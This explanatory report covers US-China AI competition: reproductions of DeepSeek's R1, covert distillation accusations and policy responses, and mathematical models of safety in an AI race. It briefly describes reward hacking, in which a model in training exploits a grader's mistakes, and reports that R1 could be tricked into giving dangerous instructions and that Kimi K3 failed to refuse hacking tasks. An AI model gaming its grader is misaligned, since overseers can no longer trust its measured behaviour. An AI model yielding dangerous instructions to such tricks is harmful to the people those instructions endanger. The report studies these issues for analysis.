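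The American company Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to repeat all of DeepSeek's training stages and share the code and data. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Open-R1's results as competitive with R1. That is generous for the Open-R1 model in Zhang and colleagues' survey, which scored 36.7 percent on the AIME math exam, compared with 55.5 percent for DeepSeek's model of the same size.

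Other teams repeated the reinforcement learning itself. Zhang and colleagues compare 15 such projects, including ones from ByteDance, Xiaomi and the Berkeley-based Agentica. Three used PPO rather than GRPO, and several changed the algorithm, so GRPO's exact formula was not essential. More importantly, the projects showed that a good base model can learn to reason from suitable questions and an automatic checker. However, all 15 started from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so none reproduced R1 at full size, with its base model of 671 billion.

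American researchers thus adopted a Chinese method that had grown out of American research. Besides building on PPO, DeepSeek trained its base model with a technique from Meta researchers for predicting several tokens at once. The base model's training data also contained web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately. The later accusations of covert distillation against Chinese developers are a separate issue.

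### American companies on Chinese models

American companies also build products directly on Chinese weights. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that the dispute over distillation has made borrowing look as if it goes only one way. The best-documented cases come from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees' Republican chairmen want American companies to stop depending on Chinese AI, but much of their evidence on adoption comes from the companies themselves.

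Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 Chinese model families it has deployed. It estimates that it could drop most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company paid the Chinese developers anything, so payments to those developers are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

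Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere, now owned by SpaceX, has told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). By contrast, the legal AI company Harvey had built its first in-house model on Kimi K3 by late August, less than six weeks after K3's launch, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

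The House committee found that companies choose Chinese models for their price, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination. These companies mainly gain a finished capability. Harvey and Anysphere also gain practice in the later stages of training, but still depend on others for the base model.

### Which countries do research together

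Published research also creates ties between countries. Gallo and colleagues measured these ties using 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1,239,696 other papers, published up to 2023, that cite them. For each year, they counted the papers that researchers in each pair of countries wrote together and the citations between the two countries.

Raw counts favour large countries. In 2021 researchers in Italy wrote 198 papers with colleagues in France, while those in Tunisia wrote only 52. But France accounted for about 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5 percent of Italy's. To correct for size, the team generated 500 random networks for each year. In these, each country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers, but the links between countries were otherwise random. The strength of a tie is then

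z = (w − E[w]) / σ[w],

where w is the real number of joint papers, E[w] is the average in the random networks and σ[w] is their standard deviation. Gallo and colleagues counted a tie as significant if z averaged more than 2 between 2017 and 2021.

By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical links, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The tie between the United States and China was not significant, although the two countries have produced more joint papers than any other pair since 2008. The number of joint papers kept rising, but more slowly than the two countries' total output would predict.

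Other countries have not simply chosen sides. The table shows the direction of change between 2000 and 2021 for some of the 30 countries that publish the most AI research.

| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the US, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, further from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
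| Closer to China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |

These trends are not allegiances, and India still had a significant tie with the United States at the end of the period. Some placements also depend on the method. In an alternative version of the analysis, Australia moved closer to both countries. Gallo and colleagues see countries with growing ties to both as bridges that keep knowledge moving, but they did not test whether ideas pass through them. The AI papers they studied also predate the release of ChatGPT, and frontier companies don't publish everything they know. So the study is better evidence about academic partnerships than about how training recipes reach rival developers today.

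### Does safety knowledge travel too?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 how to train AI systems on human preferences, and DeepSeek used a later version of this method to train its R1 model. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness, and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

DeepSeek also published a warning that any developer can use. When another model assigns the rewards, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to grade reasoning, and introduced preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. Guo and colleagues were also fairly open about R1's weaknesses, rating its built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledging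 that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions or weaken its protections with further training.

The teams that reproduced R1 mostly omitted its safety training. All 15 reinforcement learning projects in Zhang and colleagues' comparison rewarded accuracy, and some also rewarded format or length, but none rewarded safe behaviour. That is understandable for small research models, but it shows that methods for making a model capable can spread without the methods for making it safe.

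Companies also learn from one another's safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined American and European companies in promising to publish one. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning levels and red lines, similar to the capability thresholds of American developers. But practice remains uneven. A year later, for example, Kimi K3 failed to refuse hacking tasks.

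### Would secrecy preserve a lead?

Secrecy has given leading developers some time, but apparently not much. DeepSeek soon matched some of o1-preview's scores without having OpenAI's training method. Five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to the House committee. The committee does not name the developer, which may benefit commercially from alarm about Chinese rivals, and skill at building exploits is not general capability. Neither case shows how much faster followers would have moved if the leader had published everything.

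Before DeepSeek published the method behind R1, only a handful of well-funded developers had trained strong reasoning models. About 100 days later, many teams, some of them at universities, had tried the method on small models. Secrecy may therefore limit the number of followers more than it delays the strongest one. That would make it more useful to a government that fears misuse by many small groups than to one that fears a single capable rival.

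Chinese developers also have ideas of their own. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that R1's efficiency gains came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot itself developed its method for coordinating many AI agents. Fedasiuk wants sanctions on companies that copy American models through fraud, but expects that stopping the copying would slow Chinese progress rather than end it.

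Closing the channels would hurt American universities and startups, which read the same papers and download the same weights as Chinese companies. Restrictions can also send customers to competitors. In June 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 around the same time. In *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026), Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the comparison site Arena, says such restrictions can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor. The timing is consistent with his claim, but it doesn't show how many customers switched because of the controls.

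China could also restrict what it shares. Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. American companies could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but they would lose later improvements. American researchers who use Chinese models to make training data would lose them too. Microsoft, for example, used R1 to write solutions and tests for KodCode, a set of 484,000 programming problems for training other models.

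## Training on a rival's outputs

Microsoft could openly train on R1's answers because DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to use. American developers forbid rivals to train on their closed models' answers. In 2026, they and the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing so through false accounts. This is covert distillation, which means distillation from a rival's model through concealed access that breaks the rival's terms of service.

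### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the classic way to pass on a large "teacher" model's abilities to a smaller "student". For a language model it works like this:

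1. Give both models the same text.
2. Record the probability that each model gives to every possible next token.
3. Measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring them closer, and repeat with more text.

The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student gives them 60, 30 and 10. The loss is about 0.60, and it would fall to 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the teacher's figures to 69, 21 and 10 percent, which gives the student a clearer view of the wrong answers that the teacher finds plausible.

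Outsiders rarely get these probabilities, because companies that sell access to a closed model mostly send back only text. The student then has to learn from the tokens that the teacher happened to write:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. In the example, an outsider who repeats the question sees "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" about once in twelve. A single answer conceals the other probabilities, but over very many answers the average loss is the same as in the classic method at temperature 1. So withholding the probabilities makes distillation less efficient without preventing it, and outsiders make up the difference with volume.

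Classic distillation transfers the teacher's uncertainty about each token as well as its answers, but it normally requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Training on sampled text transfers solutions, style, ways of using software tools and any reasoning included in the text. Neither method gives the student's developer the teacher's weights, its training data or the engineering skill needed to train the next model. Abilities that the prompts never call on mostly don't transfer either. If the teacher refuses a dangerous request, the training text contains a refusal instead of a demonstration of the skill.

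A company can use a stronger model's outputs for more than imitation, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It can have the stronger model write tens of thousands of practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially valuable for work that a simple program cannot mark. The weaker model learns from grades on its own solutions, so it isn't limited to copying the stronger model's.

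Anthropic's main safety argument against covert distillation is that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Monitoring and account bans are part of the service that runs a model, so distillation cannot copy them. Trained refusals carry over only if the distilled model's developer leaves them in the training data. But that developer could also add its own safety training, so weak safeguards are a choice the developer makes and not an unavoidable result of distillation.

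### The accusations and the evidence

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said it had traced some of the activity to accounts linked to DeepSeek employees. Around the same time, Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

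Anthropic's disclosure of 23 February was much more detailed. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In June it made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, compiles these figures.

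| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

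MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the February total and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could still make a useful training set, since the Light-R1 project matched DeepSeek's own small model with about half as many examples. The comparison is rough because an exchange may not yield a usable example.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic published these conclusions and an approximation of one typical prompt, but not the underlying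 records, so SCSP treats the counts as allegations. Anthropic also has an interest in making these claims, because it sells a competing product and campaigns for export controls on chips. The details still make a stronger case than the counts alone, particularly for MiniMax, whose activity Anthropic detected before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The most prominent accusation came with less evidence. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform built for large-scale distillation. He gave no details of how the government knew this, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. The previous day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government was finding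 "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to a model's outputs. A model trained on those outputs can pick it up, so a watermark test that outsiders could repeat would be good evidence of distillation.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, offers two other clues in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). K3 often identifies itself as Claude, and its language closely resembles Fable's. The first clue is weak, because a model can pick up Claude's name from the many Claude conversations posted online. The resemblance to Fable is stronger evidence, because Fable was new and ordinary web data would have contained less of its writing.

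In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In April a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the American claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry, according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The day after the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a common, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation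 Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, and Kratsios had also called legitimate distillation vital to innovation, but this doesn't address the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts.

The companies have said little. Moonshot did not respond to Johnson's request for comment before publication. DeepSeek has said that OpenAI's answers entered its training data through ordinary web pages, but that explanation concerns an earlier model and does not address the Claude accounts.

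In *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), the state-run China Daily also accused the United States of blaming China while leaving its own companies free to distil Chinese open models. American companies are free to do so mostly because the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

### How much of China's progress it explains

In November the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depended on abilities extracted from American models through distillation.

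McGuire argues more narrowly that a company can skip a significant part of an enormously expensive training process, at almost no cost, by querying a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times. The rest of the process still requires computing power, which comes largely from American chips. McGuire also worries that American companies may be unable to justify spending billions on models that others can copy for nothing. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, goes further in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), suggesting that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 percent of the cost and will try to overtake when American funding falters. Harrigan offers no evidence for such a plan, and it is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' own research.

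Fedasiuk, by contrast, thinks Washington overrates distillation because it helps Chinese companies get a model started on step-by-step reasoning but does not replace their own research.

Benchmarks cannot show how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. SCSP estimates that the American lead on one of Epoch AI's indexes fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. If the accusations are right, Chinese companies were distilling American models both when the gap narrowed and when it widened again, so distillation alone can't explain the changes. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that the companies must find distillation valuable, given the scale and persistence of the campaigns, but that public evidence does not show how central it is to any one company's training.

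The effect of making distillation harder is a better test. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. Increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). According to the article, Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of weeks, but new American limits on computing power could add months by pushing the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot similarly expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power.

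This evidence is thin because it comes from anonymous sources and the two restrictions arrived close together. It also covers only one release, and a company that permanently lost access to American models might fall further behind with each generation. For now, it supports the view that covert distillation saves Chinese companies time and money but is not the main reason they can compete. McGuire and Fedasiuk could both accept that view, and they differ mainly on the remedy. McGuire wants to cut off the chips needed for the rest of training, while Fedasiuk wants sanctions on companies that commit fraud.

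### What companies can do

Developers can check who their customers are and monitor what they do. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on the account types most often used for fraud and built software that looks for patterns of distillation across accounts. But Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over six weeks, or 26 a day, which is no more than a busy programmer might need. The Brookings scholar Kyle Chan told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers.

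A developer can instead make its outputs less useful for training. The September advisory recommended changing a model's responses when the developer suspects malicious distillation, and Anthropic says it is working on similar measures that would not affect legitimate customers. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers, perhaps without knowing why. These defences seem to be improving, if the report about Z.ai is right. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also described American developers clamping down on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on.

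Companies would find more campaigns if they pooled what they know, since the same people often target several of them. Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other developers and cloud providers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged some cooperation. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that companies were sharing little because they were unsure what was allowed under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The concern has some basis, because three companies that control much of a market could use a shared blacklist to shut out a legitimate customer or a small rival.

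A Just Security article argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information, because they would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But this requires a judgement in each case, and cautious company lawyers will limit what their employers share. The Law Reform Institute, the author's employer, has therefore asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which assured companies that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. The institute also wants Congress to put such protection into law. In November the House committees were still recommending better sharing of threat information.

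### What Washington has done

The Trump administration set out its policy on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Kratsios. The administration accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. It promised to warn American companies about the campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

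The memorandum's weakness is enforcement. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from a think tank that had already called for government action, points out that the memorandum names no specific penalties and leaves out the link between distillation and chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that it would worry Chinese developers. By December, the administration had delivered on part of the memorandum, but the promise to hold companies to account remained largely unfulfilled. The September advisory gave companies information and defensive advice, and a Commerce Department rule of 19 November restricted Chinese access to large amounts of computing power from American chips abroad.

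Congress has a more detailed plan, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The Act would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department identifies foreign organisations that have extracted abilities from closed American models, and the suppliers of fraudulent accounts.
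2. The government publishes a list of the attackers and reports to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. A committee of officials votes on adding each organisation to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, software or technology.
4. The president may also freeze an organisation's American property and ban dealings with it.

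Just Security sees the president's discretion as a strength because it lets the United States offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops. It also values the public reports, since the debate has so far depended heavily on disclosures by the companies that say they were targeted. However, critics cited by 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, fear that the government would rely on those same disclosures under the Act, and want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. IAPS adds that the bill does nothing about antitrust uncertainty and does not classify model extraction as trade-secret theft, a classification that would make sanctions possible under a 2022 intellectual property law.

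By mid-November the Act had not become law, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. The Act could become law as part of the annual defence bill, whose negotiated text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, but that bill would still need approval from Congress and the president's signature.

Even without the Act, the administration can add companies to the Entity List or impose sanctions under emergency economic powers. Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but the administration does not appear to have imposed any over distillation, and Hansen was still calling for them in November. Diplomacy may be one reason. Chan suggested in April that Trump might not want to upset relations before a planned visit to Beijing.

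Sanctions also have practical limits. Z.ai is already on the Entity List and has kept releasing competitive models. Freezing a company's property and banning dealings with it would be stronger, but could disrupt payments, hosting and licensing for American businesses that have built products on Chinese models. Sanctions on a few companies also can't easily contain abilities that have already spread. Other Chinese developers can learn from the published methods and open weights of a company that distilled an American model, without using false accounts themselves.

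### Where the law could draw the line

Lawful and unlawful distillation can look the same at every stage an investigator sees. The prompts may be ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Developers use the same training method to distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some sell distillation as a service. Any customer can save the answers it has paid for and train on them later, which is why Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable.

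As SCSP argues, permission separates the cases, but a law based only on permission would cover too much. 何 cites critics who say the Model Theft Act relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. A law against using others' work without consent would also raise awkward questions about American developers, which face many lawsuits for training on copyrighted material.

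The term "distillation attack" still has no settled definition. In October, Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides proposed a separate House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, that would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define it. The institute would then write voluntary standards against distillation by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

The critics of the Model Theft Act propose a narrower test that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction of a model's abilities. Fedasiuk's distinction between the technique and industrial-scale fraud leads to much the same place. Requiring both elements gives sensible results in most cases:

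| Case | Deliberate fraud? | Systematic extraction? | Sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains on answers from a model published for such use | No | Yes | No |
| A developer's web data happens to include a rival's answers | No | No | No |
| A customer using its real name trains a small model against the terms of service | No | Perhaps | No, but the developer could sue for breach of contract |
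| A student uses a false name to ask a few hundred questions | Yes | No | No, but the developer could close the account |
| A company uses thousands of false accounts to collect training data for a rival model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fraud is also easier to prove than distillation. Account records can show false identities and coordinated use, but the proof that a company trained on a rival's outputs is usually held by that company. A workable law would therefore let the government act on the fraud and the pattern of requests, publish a summary of its evidence and give the accused a chance to reply.

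A test based on account fraud would miss some important cases. The House committees found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. If a supplier uses its real name to obtain a model's answers and then sells them to a Chinese developer, there may be no fraud, even though the developer gets the same training data. Governments could extend the law to such sales, but they would then have to decide which sales of model-written data are legitimate.

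## Whether competition between frontiers makes AI less safe

Anthropic wants to stop covert distillation partly to protect the American lead. In July 2026 its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put that lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A longer lead would help Anthropic's business, but it would make AI safer only if the leader spent the extra time on precautions and the followers did not take bigger risks to catch up. Most research on these two conditions uses mathematical models because researchers cannot rerun the AI race under different rules.

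### The race model

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

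Teams may also care who wins. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can do one of two things:

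1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which gives the follower 1 − e, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
2. It can overtake. To make up the distance Δ it has to take fewer precautions than the leader, with a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ.

The follower stays behind as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to

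s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The follower would get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

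A lead of 0.2 here means the speed a team would gain by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions, not a length of time. Nobody has measured Δ or e for real developers, so the formula may help identify what makes a race more dangerous, but it can't measure how dangerous the present one is.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. At µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

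| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, risk rises because the top two tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so with µ = 2 it is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

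The race is never more dangerous when teams don't know where they stand than when they do, because a team that doesn't know its own position can't tell whether cutting corners would help. At maximum enmity, the race is generally most dangerous when every team knows where all the teams stand, since a leader that can see a close rival drops its precautions. At low enmity, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' positions than for each to know only its own.

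Public rankings give frontier developers nearly full information about each other's released models, but not about the models they keep in-house. If this part of the model is right, independent testing would make the race more dangerous by telling developers more about their rivals. Later models suggest that the effect of this information depends on how the race works.

### Luck, profits and learning

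In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its odds of winning are e^(md) to 1, where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 6, a state that is 0.2 ahead wins about 77 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches its value in the original model, lead divided by enmity. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's odds less, and states generally take more precautions.

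The effect of sharing information also depends on luck. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, letting states see each other's capabilities made the race more dangerous than keeping them private only when m was above about 6. Below that, openness was safer, partly because states that found they were far apart in capability competed less hard.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This made the race more dangerous, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version is more realistic for AI, since both American and Chinese developers release powerful models regardless of who is ahead.

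Companies also earn money long before anyone wins a final prize. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team earns nothing in a round if it is caught cutting corners. Suppose there are two teams, cutting corners doubles a team's speed, and precautions cost a tenth of the market's value. The careful team then earns more per round than its rival if the chance of discovery is above 32.5 percent. Outside testing that exposes bad practice therefore reduces the incentive to cut corners, although a large enough final prize could still make doing so more profitable.

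Learning between teams has two opposite effects on the leader's safety, Δ/e. If the follower copies half of a 0.2 lead, Δ falls to 0.1, and at an enmity of 1 the leader's safety falls from 0.2 to 0.1. But a follower that can soon match whatever the leader builds also loses less by coming second, so e should fall too. If e fell to 0.25, the leader's safety would rise to 0.4. Learning therefore makes the race safer only if it shrinks the advantage of winning proportionally more than the lead. That may be true for a company that stands to lose a few months of sales, but it is less likely for a government that fears what its rival could do in those months.

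*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) considers the extreme case of learning, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. In Gan's model, laboratories in this position slow down to the pace they would choose together. Real publication fits this case only partly, because a laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that does some research privately has a reason to speed up again. Current practice is particularly far from Gan's ideal because the leading American companies keep their best models closed while many of the followers publish theirs.

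The model also shows why laboratories might go so much faster than they would like to as a group. Each laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a sensitivity κ to arriving early, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three laboratories, Gan uses r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the monthly figure is r, or 0.25 percent. The racing laboratories take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period of development, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent.

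Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison between cases is more useful. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, finding that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

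Safety rules may achieve less than they seem to if they don't limit how fast laboratories develop AI. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

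Companies also learn about safety from one another's releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can release a model now or test it first and release it later. If the two models are likely to share the same flaws, one firm's release shows the other whether its own model is safe, so both may wait in the hope that the other releases first. But similarity also makes firms more likely to release too early, because if one model is safe the other probably is too, which makes being first more valuable. The more distillation and published methods make models alike, the stronger both effects should be.

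### When rivals can respond to each other

In most of these models, teams choose only once, but real developers can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore lets two firms change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's technology improves.

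Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. The firms' behaviour then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing development.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and all-out racing cannot, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

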